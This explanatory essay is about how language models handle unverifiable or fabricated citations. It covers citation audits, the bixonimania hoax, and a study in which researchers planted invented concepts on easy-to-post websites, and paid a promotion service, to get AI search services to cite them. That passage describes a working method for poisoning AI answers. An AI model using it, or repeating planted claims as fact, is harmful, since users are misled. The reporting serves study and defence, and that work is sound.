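# How Language Models Should Treat Authoritative-Looking Sources They Cannot Verify

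## What is a source that a model cannot verify?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them questions that cite a study, a statistic, a court ruling or a leaked memo. Often the model cannot confirm these sources. A source is *unverified* if the model has not been able to confirm that it exists and contains what someone attributes to it. Some unverified sources are real but obscure. Others are *fabricated citations*, which are references that a person or a model has invented to works that do not exist.

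Suppose a user preparing a talk on teenagers' mental health asks a chatbot for a slide on the finding that about 20% of adolescents had anxiety symptoms. The user says that Keyes, Kreski and Li reported this in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2022. The model has no web access and cannot recall the paper. The reference looks credible because Katherine Keyes is an epidemiologist who works on this subject, the journal is a leading one, and the full reference has a volume, an issue, page numbers and a DOI (the permanent code publishers give articles). Details like these are *authority cues*, surface features that suggest reliability.

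The reference appeared in the "Make America Healthy Again" report that the US government issued in May 2025, and the newsletter thecausativeagent reprinted the reference in full. The paper it cites does not exist. Keyes told reporters from the news outlet NOTUS that she had not written it, and the reporters counted seven sources cited in the report that did not appear to exist. A model without tools that saw the reference in a user's message would have had none of this information.

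### Existence, content and truth

A citation raises three separate questions: whether the work exists, whether it contains what is attributed to it, and whether the claim is true. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of 100 fabricated citations at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, treats a citation as an assurance that the earlier work exists and supports the citing paper's claim. Even then, the claim may be false, because a real paper, accurately quoted, can be wrong.

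The Keyes paper clearly did not exist. The link was dead, and the journal issue held no papers on the topic, as Fortune (2025) reported. A spokesman for the publisher told the news agency AFP that no JAMA journal had published it, according to eNCA's *'Make America Healthy Again' report cites nonexistent studies*. Few references are checked that thoroughly. Usually someone searches a database, and a failed search does not prove that the work is imaginary. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference-checking software, calls a citation hallucinated if nobody can find an authoritative source that matches all its essential details: title, authors, link or identifier, venue and year. This definition is workable, but it depends on how far the search reaches. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of references in AI survey papers, warns that indexes often lack workshop papers,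 theses and technical reports, so people had to settle many cases by hand.

A reference can get details wrong and still point to a real paper. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for 100 computer-science references. Fifteen were fully correct, 17 matched no known paper, and 68 pointed to a real paper but got something wrong, such as a co-author, the journal or the year. If every detail must be right, 85 of the 100 could be called hallucinated. Only the 17 count when the question is whether the source exists, because a reader with the right title and the wrong year can still find the paper.

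A *misattributed citation* refers to a real work that does not contain what someone claims it does. Fortune noted that the "Make America Healthy Again" report also misinterpreted several real studies. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) sorts such errors into nine kinds, from factual slips that are fairly easy to spot to errors of meaning that require a real understanding of the source. It splits the vague category of "misinterpretation" into claims that are too general for the evidence and claims that are too specific. A model needs the text of the source to catch either kind, even if it recognises the title.

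Whether a source exists, whether it supports a claim, and whether the claim is true are separate questions. Suppose a student writes that smoking causes lung cancer and cites a reference that a chatbot made up. The reference has no content to check, but the claim is still true. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in *The Lancet* existed and did suggest a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but there is no such link.

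The 20% figure in the Keyes case may be about right. Keyes told NOTUS that her group had "certainly done research on this topic." Without the paper, there is one less reason to accept the figure, and we are left with the *prior*, the probability given to a claim before considering the new source. Probability theory addresses how much an unconfirmed citation should add to a prior.

### How a model stores facts

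A model's learned knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The training program has the model predict the next word in a passage, compares the prediction with the actual word, and changes the weights to make the actual word slightly more likely next time. Over trillions of words, the weights come to encode facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, because those facts help the model predict text. Each fact is spread across many weights rather than stored in one place, and each of those weights also helps encode many other facts.

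Training a model to predict text does not require it to track where a fact came from. When a hundred documents repeat the same finding, their effects on the model blend together, and the model can predict the text just as well without being able to name any of them. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes models as "often oblivious" to the sources of their knowledge. It reports attaching an identifier to each training document and teaching the model to cite it, which worked on synthetic data. *DebugLM* (2026) does something similar with tags for different parts of the training data. Developers have to build in such tags during training and cannot add them to a finished model, and nobody yet knows whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources. According to the survey *Tracing the Data Trail*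 (2026), current models are not designed to link facts to their sources. So when an ordinary chatbot states a fact from its weights and then names a source, it has usually generated the source separately, and the fact may have come from somewhere else.

Bibliographic details are facts like any others, and a model retains them very unevenly. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the results for accuracy and relevance. Across 16 models of known size, one formula accounted for about 60% of the variation in quality:

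quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of weights in the model, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for how often the topic came up in training), and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitted values of α and β were 1.48 and 0.46, and γ is a constant. With these values, making a model ten times larger improves its recall about as much as moving to a topic with 1,600 times as many works. Even large models still recall obscure topics less well. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best performer, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

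This is why a model's failure to recall a paper is weak evidence against the paper. The references that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got right had a median of 2,419 citations, and the median was still 806 for the 405-billion-weight version. Niimi found that GPT-4.1's accuracy began to climb at around 90 citations and came close to word-for-word reproduction only near 1,200. Most genuine papers never receive 90 citations. Both experiments asked models to produce references, which is harder than recognising one that a user supplies, so the figures probably overstate how often a model would fail to recognise a paper. Even so, a model may have no usable memory of a sound paper with a dozen citations.

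Models have some internal indication of what they can recall. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable parts and finds patterns that track whether the model recognises a named person or thing as one it can recall facts about. These patterns could help with citations, but they could also mislead, because Keyes and *JAMA Pediatrics* may both be familiar to a model when the paper that joins them is not.

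A source's date also matters because a model has no training data from after its *training cutoff*. A model with a September 2024 cutoff may have been trained on a paper from 2022 but not on one from 2025, so its failure to recall the 2025 paper is no evidence about whether that paper exists.

*Retrieval* gets round some of this. A search engine or database fetches documents and places them in the model's context, the text in front of the model when it answers. The model can then work from the passage itself, and the passage has an address that a user can open. But the system has to run the search in the first place. Live search is slow and expensive, so chatbots do not run one for every query, as CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) explains. And what comes back may disagree with the weights. Researchers call this a *knowledge conflict*: a disagreement between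 a model's learned beliefs and its context, or between documents in the context. ("Belief" here means no more than the probability that a model's answers give to a claim.)

### Four routes to the model

Unverified sources reach a model through the user's message, through retrieved documents, through the training data and through the model's own output.

When a user's message cites a source, a model without tools can use what it learned in training to judge whether the journal exists, whether these authors work in the field, whether the volume number fits the year and whether 20% is plausible. An impossible detail, such as a publication date before the journal's founding, is strong evidence that something is wrong. Consistent details are much weaker evidence that the source is real, since a good forgery has them too. If the user pastes in the text of the study, the model can check the claim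 against that text, but it can't check whether the text is genuine.

With a search tool, the model can follow the DOI, open the issue's contents page and query an index. Smith and colleagues tested the reliability of this sort of automatic check by comparing their own checker with human reviewers over 301 ratings. Smith co-founded the company behind the checker, and the other four authors ran the comparison. The checker never passed a fake as real, but it failed to confirm 17 real papers, and each of those references contained at least one error. A successful lookup was therefore much stronger evidence than a failed one.

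A model can read a page that a search returns, but the works cited on that page are as unconfirmed as anything a user might type. Without further tools, it can only compare the retrieved documents with one another and with its own stored knowledge. With tools, it can look for the cited work, but an index entry doesn't prove that the work exists. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, by the librarian Aaron Tay, examines a non-existent paper credited to two real researchers, Williamson and Piattoeva. Google Scholar had a record for it, and papers dated 2019 and 2021 cited it, years before most people had used a chatbot. A model that took the record as proof would have accepted the paper as real. Trying to open the work itself is a better test, and it would have failed here because the paper doesn't exist.

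Training data is the hardest of the four to check because the model no longer has the documents when it answers a question. Without tools, it generally cannot tell whether a finding it learned came from a journal, a forum post or an invented reference that many pages copied. With tools, it can search for the source as it would for one a user supplied, but the search may return the same pages that put the mistake in the training data.

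The last route is the model's own output. In a separate piece for a university library, Tay explains that general-purpose chatbots make up plausible references from patterns in their training data instead of looking them up. In an example from Niimi, GPT-4.1 was asked for papers on a marketing technique and produced an article by "Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora" that does not exist. Some of the surnames, the opening words of the title and the name of the journal seem to come from different real studies.

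Without tools, a model can do little to check a reference except generate it again and see whether the details change. In Smith and colleagues' data, eight of the nine political science references from one very small model were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, each time with a different year. With tools, a model can look up a reference before giving it, but search does not prevent all invented references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models with real search results still made up between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they gave. The newest models seem to be much better. In November 2026 the Russian journalist Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reported a Stanford study in which they hardly ever invented references.

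A model can also invoke a source without naming one. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, searched several hundred thousand chatbot answers for phrases that appeal to research, reports or experts. They found such phrases in 31.9% of the answers and a written-out web address in 1.33%. A phrase like "research shows" doesn't identify a source, so the reader can't even check whether one exists.

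### Two ways to be wrong

A model that cannot confirm a source can err by believing a fabrication or by rejecting something real.

*谁的锅？* ("Whose Fault?"; 李 and 梅, 2026) describes how two Israeli scientists made the first mistake. They asked Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed IDs, the catalogue numbers of biomedical papers, into formatted references for a commentary in the journal *PNAS*, and they did not check the result. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. *PNAS* retracted the commentary in July 2026, nine months after publication, citing both the references and an AI-generated figure. If the PubMed IDs belonged to real papers, as they presumably did, the scientists lost real support for their argument by trusting invented references. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for the same mistake.

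A model can misinform users by rejecting something real. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity's reply suggested that sensational claims of this kind probably came from misinformation. The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a training cutoff of September 2024, but CJR attributes the error to the decision not to search the web, not to the cutoff. When its researchers asked the same question two days later, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. A model can reject a genuine paper published last month in the same way.

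Making a model more suspicious leads it to accept fewer fabrications but also to reject more real papers. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, writes about human readers, but uses a distinction from signal detection theory that applies equally to models. *Sensitivity* is how well a judge tells sound claims from unsound ones, and the *criterion* is how much reassurance the judge demands before accepting a claim. Raising only the criterion produces *blanket scepticism*, which is lower trust in all sources, including valid ones. Reducing both kinds of error together requires better sensitivity.

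We also need a fair way to score the judge. *Calibration* measures how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration is measured over many answers. Kubsch assesses a single answer by the evidence the judge had at the time, whatever the outcome. By that standard, a model without web access could reasonably have left open whether the Keyes paper existed. ChatGPT, whose training data had ended sixteen months earlier, had no good reason to be sure that nothing had happened in Caracas.

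## How common are fabricated references, and how do they reach a model?

Fabricated references are still rare in published research, but they have become much more common since 2023. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one of the two largest audits so far, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. It estimates that papers added to these four collections in 2025 contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. The data ended in August, so this total assumes that the trend continued to December.

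A 2026 audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). The share of papers containing a fabricated citation rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026.

Computer scientists have found higher rates at their own conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language processing. It confirmed at least one non-existent reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). The ACL organisers then checked the final versions of papers accepted for 2026 and found non-existent references in more than 100 of them.

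Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared papers from four supercomputing conferences before and after chatbots arrived. They found no non-existent references in the 2021 papers, but 13 of the 353 papers from 2025 contained a total of 38.

The dates suggest that chatbots are involved but don't prove that a chatbot wrote any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues also mention paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) and deliberate manipulation as possible causes. Zhao and colleagues add some evidence for chatbots, finding that arXiv subfields with more AI-styled writing also had more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44). None of the 353 papers that Bienz and colleagues read acknowledged using AI to generate citations, although all four conferences required authors to disclose AI use.

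### How an audit decides that a reference does not exist

Auditors can't search everywhere, so they work by elimination. Zhao and colleagues searched for each reference's title in an index built from the large scholarly databases Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references and left more than five million unmatched. They then used a language model to filter out entries that were not academic works, such as news articles, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the remaining titles again, more carefully, reduced it to 1.54%, or about 1.7 million references. Finally, they searched Google Scholar.

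The references that survived all this were still a mixture of inventions, typing errors and obscure real works. The researchers therefore did not try to judge them one by one. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, so they treated that level as the ordinary error rate of their method and counted only the rise above it:

hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before chatbots

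By August 2025 the result was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law.

Subtracting a baseline removes only errors that stay constant, not those that grew over the same years. If authors began to cite more blog posts, model documentation and other material that the databases do not cover, some of those citations would end up in the estimate of fabricated references. The method also misses invented references that borrow a real title, because it checks only titles.

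Topaz and colleagues did judge references individually. They took the 97.1 million that had a DOI or a PubMed number, looked up each number, and compared the registered details with the citation. If the two disagreed and the title did not appear in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar, they treated the reference as suspect, then filtered out false alarms and checked by hand. This gives much firmer evidence about each case, but it leaves out about 28 million references without an identifier, and an invented reference may well have none.

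The two methods produce very different estimates for biomedicine. The *Lancet* count is about one fabrication per 24,000 references checked, while Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central in August 2025 is one in 370. The gap is partly because the *Lancet* figure includes 2023, when fabrications were rarer, but the *Lancet* rate for 2025 alone is still about thirty times lower than the other estimate. The true rate probably lies between them, since the stricter method misses some fabrications and the looser one may count real works as fabricated.

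Many references that look suspicious turn out not to be fabricated when checked by hand. Sakai and colleagues used software to flag 2,950 papers that cited a title with no close match in the databases. They then searched for the flagged references themselves and confirmed a fabrication in 295 of those papers, or one in ten. A single flag was weak evidence, since only about 5% of papers with one flag contained a fabrication, compared with 77% of papers with four or more.

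Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, similarly narrowed 113,588 references in computing-education papers down to 464 candidates and confirmed 30 fabrications, in 14 papers. Many discrepancies came from the publisher's database rather than the authors. For example, the database had "Ches nevar" where the PDF correctly had "Chesñevar". Automatic reference-checking tools also wrongly flag genuine references. In Badalova and Mayr's test of five tools, even the most lenient flagged 20 of 71.

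### How 17% became 0.14%

The clearest example of an audit going wrong is *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, by the information-systems researcher Kemal İlter. In the first version, which appeared in January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no identifiable work, and took this as a sign of widespread hallucination. After a reader asked how the 17% fitted with the paper's own breakdown of the failures, İlter rechecked the data and, in November 2026, published a corrected rate of about 0.14%.

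Most of the error came from extracting references from PDF files. Extraction often loses the spaces between words, so a DOI can run into the text that follows it. The first program would take a valid DOI with "URLhttps" stuck to the end, look up the whole string, find nothing, and label the DOI a hallucination. Of the 154 citations it classed as broken links, 116 had extra text attached and 33 were cut short. The program also misidentified pieces of tables and captions as references, and it extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers.

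For the second audit, İlter collected 9,281 references from the source files of all 50 papers. The new program checked each one against the DOI system, arXiv, Crossref and OpenAlex, and recorded a failed lookup as "not checked" instead of "not found". İlter reviewed the 326 doubtful references with help from an AI assistant. Thirteen of the 9,012 references to scholarly works that the audit could check were fabricated.

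İlter also traced the 939 citations that the first audit had labeled phantoms, and none was a fabrication. The new program confirmed 652 of them as the works cited. Another 208 matched no reference in the papers and were probably scraps of text. The rest were real works with a wrong identifier, web pages and similar material, or references that İlter examined by hand. The first audit had also missed all thirteen actual fabrications, nine of which were in papers from which its program had extracted nothing.

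The thirteen were hard to catch because most contained real parts. İlter calls nine of them *chimeric references*, which combine plausible details, some from real publications, into a publication that does not exist. One cites Self-Refine, a well-known paper, with the correct arXiv number but an invented list of authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Anyone who looks up the number will find a real paper. Denny and colleagues found the same pattern in 17 of their 30 fabrications, which attached false authors to a real title.

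The corrected figure rests on İlter's verdicts, which nobody checked independently, and on a sample covering one subject over four and a half months. Four references remained unresolved, but even if all four were fabricated, the rate would rise only to 0.19%, so it is safe to say the original estimate was about a hundred times too high.

Because fabricated references are rare, even an accurate checker can flag more real references than fabricated ones. Suppose that 14 of every 10,000 references are fabricated, and that a checker catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. It will flag 14 fabricated references and about 100 real ones, so about seven of every eight flags will be wrong. The same applies to a model that checks references for a user.

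### Rates per reference and per paper

The audits give two kinds of base rate, which headline writers often confuse. The *Lancet* per-reference percentage below was calculated from the totals.

| Audit | What it covered | Fabricated references | Papers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | arXiv, bioRxiv and PubMed Central, August 2025 | 0.21% to 0.39% | no single level given |
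| Zhao and colleagues | SSRN, August 2025 | 1.91% | no single level given |
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers, 2023 to early 2026 | 0.004% | 0.36% in early 2026 |
| *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* | 50 AI survey papers, 2025–26 | 0.14% | 8% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-processing conferences, 2025 | not counted | 2.6% |
| Bienz and colleagues | Four supercomputing conferences, 2025 | 38 (no rate given) | 3.7% |
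| Denny and colleagues | One computing-education conference, 2026 | 17 (no rate given) | 2.3% |

Roughly one to four in every thousand references are fabricated in most recent collections, though the rate is higher on SSRN and far lower by the strict biomedical count. Two to four per cent of recent computing papers contain at least one fabricated reference.

The rate per paper is higher because each paper has many references, and one fabrication is enough for the paper to count. If a fraction *p* of references is fabricated, and fabrications fall at random, a paper with *n* references has this chance of containing at least one:

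1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

İlter's survey papers had about 180 checkable references each. With *p* at 0.00144, the formula predicts that 23% of the papers, or 11 or 12 of the 50, would contain a fabrication, but only four did. The formula overshoots because fabrications cluster, and two papers contained eleven of the thirteen. Presumably the habits that lead an author to include one unchecked reference lead to others.

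Even in those papers, nearly all the references were real. The worst paper had seven fabricated references out of 336. Zhao and colleagues also found that the typical affected paper has a few unmatched references among many good ones, and that few papers have mostly unmatched references. So a model that has confirmed most of a bibliography cannot assume the rest is sound. If it finds one fabrication, it has good reason to check the neighbouring entries more closely, though most of them will still be genuine.

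These rates apply to published papers, not to a list of references that a user has copied from a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which language models hallucinated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they generated. Newer models do much better. Bienz and colleagues tried to make ChatGPT 5 invent a reference outright and never succeeded, although its references still had wrong authors and invalid DOIs. The odds that a reference is fabricated can therefore differ a hundredfold depending on where it came from, even when it looks the same.

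None of the audits counts misattributed citations, which Zhao and colleagues consider more common than invented titles and harder to detect.

### How an invention comes to look real

Fabricated references often look credible because they use the names of real people. When Zhao and colleagues linked hallucinated references to actual researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications than the researchers credited in comparable real references. Nature (2026) reported that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, found a fabricated reference with his own name on it. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and the DOI did not lead to his preprint. Cabanac could tell at once that something was wrong, but the familiar name and famous journal could mislead a reader who did not know his work.

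Most fabricated references seem to survive both arXiv moderation and journal peer review. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators reject contain more hallucinated references than those they accept, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations still get through. The same researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. These references then appear in peer-reviewed articles, even though reviewers may never have looked them up.

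Indexes then pick up the fabricated reference. Google Scholar creates records for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. This is useful for old books and obscure reports, but it also means that a fabricated paper can get a record. Zhao and colleagues found that such records for works they could not link to any real publication have multiplied since 2024 in all four of their collections. Sakai and colleagues describe a nonexistent paper, "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly published at ACL in 2024 by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang. Google Scholar lists it, and at least two papers cite it.

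Authors can spread a fabricated reference by copying it from an index or someone else's bibliography. They may never have used a chatbot, so a non-existent reference in a paper doesn't prove that its authors used AI. Sakai and colleagues describe how copying spread errors about a real paper on safe reinforcement learning. Databases listed it with faulty details, and hundreds of later citations repeated a wrong arXiv number. An author who had opened the paper could have corrected the number.

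Sometimes a document exists under the cited title. Bienz and colleagues found a conference paper that cited a work missing from the proceedings it was attributed to. The title was on ResearchGate, where researchers can post papers without any checks. Somebody had uploaded an unfinished document under that title on the day of the conference's submission deadline, with bulleted lists in place of paragraphs and empty figures. A model that tried to open the cited work would have found this document. The same profile has since added about 40 similar papers.

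Fabricated references also spread beyond academia through reports and news stories. Lawyers have cited invented cases in court filings, and in June 2026 Hale reported in TechRadar that a report about AI by the consultancy KPMG contained many AI hallucinations. The Keyes reference spread from a government report to a newsletter. Even an article that exposes a fake reference creates another page containing the fake's title and authors, which a careless searcher may count as a match.

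Repeated citation can also mislead auditors. In their final step, Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had consistently cited a work with that title. This is a sensible way to avoid rejecting real but poorly indexed works, but it also lets through fabrications that enough authors have copied, so the audit is likely to miss the most widespread ones.

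### Bixonimania

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye disease to see whether chatbots would treat it as real. The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker described the experiment in *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* (*Nature*, April 2026). Osmanovic Thunström called it bixonimania because the name sounded ridiculous. "Mania" is a psychiatric term, so any doctor should have known that no eye condition would be called that.

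Her team uploaded two fake studies of the disease to a preprint server and filled them with clues that they were fake. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, was listed as working at Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, but neither the university nor the city exists. According to Mind Matters, the team thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy" in the acknowledgements and credited the funding to the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation" for its work in "advanced trickery". Smithsonian Magazine reports that the papers also mentioned *The Lord of the Rings* and Ross Geller from the sitcom *Friends*. One sentence read "this entire paper is made up", and another described the patients as "fifty made-up individuals".

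Chatbots were describing bixonimania as a real disease by mid-April 2024, within weeks of the first material about it going online. ThePrint reports that Microsoft's Copilot called it an "intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini advised users to see an ophthalmologist, and Perplexity gave a prevalence of one in 90,000. Chatbots also suggested bixonimania as a possible diagnosis to some users who had only described their symptoms.

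The hoax also fooled three researchers at the Maharishi Markandeshwar Institute of Medical Sciences and Research in India, who cited the fake preprints in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, as NDTV reported. They had presumably not read the preprints. The journal retracted the paper after the hoax came to light, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. Until then, anyone checking whether bixonimania was real could have found a peer-reviewed article that treated it as real.

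Companies usually release a model months after its training cutoff, so the first chatbots to describe bixonimania, a few weeks after its invention, almost certainly found it through web search. Search may also help explain why the chatbots missed the clues that the disease was fake. Search systems often give a model only a few passages from a document, so a model could have received a description of the disease without the sentence admitting that the paper was made up.

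Later answers are harder to explain. Chatbots were still producing the diagnosis in the year and a half before the *Nature* article, and by then newer models could have had the preprints, or papers citing them, in their training data. The cause matters because an error from search can disappear as soon as better pages appear, while one learned in training lasts until somebody retrains the model or gives it contrary evidence. NDTV reports that the chatbots' answers began to change after Osmanovic Thunström wrote publicly about the experiment, which again fits an error from search.

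The published answers are individual examples, so they show that chatbots could repeat the hoax as fact but not how often they did. Search does not always lead to this mistake. The Decoder describes a similar case, "Kyloren syndrome", a condition from a parody paper about mitochondria. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, presented the syndrome as a medical fact, while ChatGPT's search tool found the same paper and identified it as satire.

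### A made-up concept in AI search

In a larger experiment, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens across ten services that search the web and have a model write an answer with links to its sources. The services included ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Google AI and several Chinese services.

The researchers first asked 120 questions to find out which websites each service tended to cite. Many were sites where anyone can publish. The researchers tried to open accounts on 22 such platforms and found it fairly easy to register and post on 15. In April 2026, they published 27 articles on nine platforms. The articles covered a concept and a product that the researchers had made up, and an opinion on a technology debate that already had plenty of coverage. Every article contained at least three authority cues, such as statistics,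 quotations or links. It also contained names or numbers that appeared nowhere else, so the researchers could recognise their own material in an answer.

Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported that eight of ten services cited the made-up concept within a week, including four English-language services. Only three services cited each of the other two topics, a product and an opinion. DeepSeek cited none of the articles, and Alibaba's Qwen cited the product and the opinion but not the concept.

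A citation did not always mean that the service repeated the invented details. The researchers measured both from the day on which each service first cited an article:

| Topic | Answers citing a planted article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Made-up product | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an existing debate | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The services varied widely. ByteDance's Doubao repeated details of the concept in 66% of its answers, while Perplexity cited the articles in 37% of its answers but never repeated any details. Across all services, 17.5% of answers over the whole week cited one of the articles, including answers from the days before any service had found them.

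To see whether the first concept had been unusual, the researchers made up ten more topics, including foods, places and entertainment, and posted one article about each on three platforms. At least one service cited an article or repeated a detail for nine of the ten topics. Eight services did so for the most successful topic, but five or fewer did for six of the others.

Where an article appeared mattered more than how many copies there were. In five comparisons, the researchers put one article on a site that the services often cited and a matching article on a site that they rarely or never cited. The services favoured the article on the often-cited site every time. On the best of the other sites, it took 20 posts before any service cited one, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog produced no citations within a week. The services seem to favour certain websites heavily, even when strangers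 can publish on them within minutes.

The researchers deleted all the articles after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing them when the experiment ended four days later. By then, a user who followed the link could no longer have checked the source.

Companies already sell online posts meant to get a client's claims into chatbot answers. Liu and colleagues paid one of them $14 to promote "PedoSAT photoacoustic cryo-microtomography", a research technique they had made up. The company published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and within the hour the chatbot Doubao had cited one and repeated its details. This was a single purchase, so it does not show how often such services work.

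For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test claims about health, finance, politics or public safety. Services may treat those subjects more carefully, so the experiment's results may not apply there. The researchers also could not tell exactly why the concept spread better than the opinion, because the topics differed in several ways.

Competition from other pages is a likely reason. When someone invents a term, nobody else has written about it, so a search can return only the inventor's own pages, as it did for bixonimania. A false claim about a familiar subject appears alongside everything already published on it. But a real disease first described last month would also have only a few recent pages, so a model that treated a lack of pages as proof of a hoax would reject genuine discoveries.

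## How much should an unverified citation change a belief?

Probability theory can answer this question exactly if we can put numbers on a few things. The main tool is Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a probability of 0.30 has odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The rule is:

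odds after the citation = odds before the citation × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the citation if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, and a ratio of 6 multiplies the odds by six.

Suppose a user tells a model that a certain drug prevents migraines and cites a paper in support. The model's prior for the claim is 0.30. Assume for now that the user cites only real papers and describes them correctly. Such a user might be able to cite a supporting paper for 60% of true claims of this kind and for 10% of false ones. The second figure is above zero because real papers can be wrong, as Wakefield's was. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.1, or 6, so the odds rise from 0.43 to 2.57, a probability of 0.72.

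### Allowing for invention

The model can't be sure that the citation is real. Let *q* be the probability that it comes from a process that reports real papers. Otherwise it comes from a process that invents them, such as a chatbot writing references from memory. Suppose the inventing process produces a supporting citation 35% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, because it never looks at the evidence. The likelihood ratio is then a mixture of the two processes:

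[0.6*q* + 0.35(1 − *q*)] / [0.1*q* + 0.35(1 − *q*)]

If *q* is 0.99, the ratio is 0.5975/0.1025, or about 5.8, and the probability of the claim rises from 0.30 to 0.71. If *q* is 0.5, the ratio drops to 2.1 and the probability rises only to 0.48. If *q* is 0, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.30.

This is a version of a model from the philosophy of science. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) asked how much a reading from an untrustworthy instrument should confirm a hypothesis, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. They assumed that the instrument is either fully reliable or no better than a randomiser, and that the scientist does not know which. With the migraine numbers, their formula also gives 0.71, 0.48 and 0.30.

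Their basic model also assumes that the instrument's reliability doesn't depend on whether the hypothesis is true. This is reasonable for a thermometer but less safe for a lobbyist who cites real papers when they help and invents them when they don't, since that lobbyist will invent more often for false claims.

The sum becomes easier if we ask about the citation after it has appeared. Let *f* be the probability that this particular reference is fabricated. A real one would justify a belief of 0.72 and a fabricated one would leave it at 0.30, so the right belief is a weighted average:

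0.72(1 − *f*) + 0.30*f*

Auditors measure something close to *f* when they count the share of references that are fabricated. The value of *f* can differ from 1 − *q* because one process may produce citations more readily than the other. In the example where *q* is 0.5, *f* is 0.58.

We can now put measured rates into the formula. The audits of published papers mostly found one to four fabricated references per thousand. For model-generated references, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found hallucination rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) classed 35.3% of responses from the five models first released in 2026 as fabricated.

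| Where the reference came from | Share fabricated (*f*) | Belief in the migraine claim |
|---|---|---|
| A published paper | 0.1% to 0.4% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 0.67 |
| Five models released in 2026 | 35.3% | 0.57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 0.48 |

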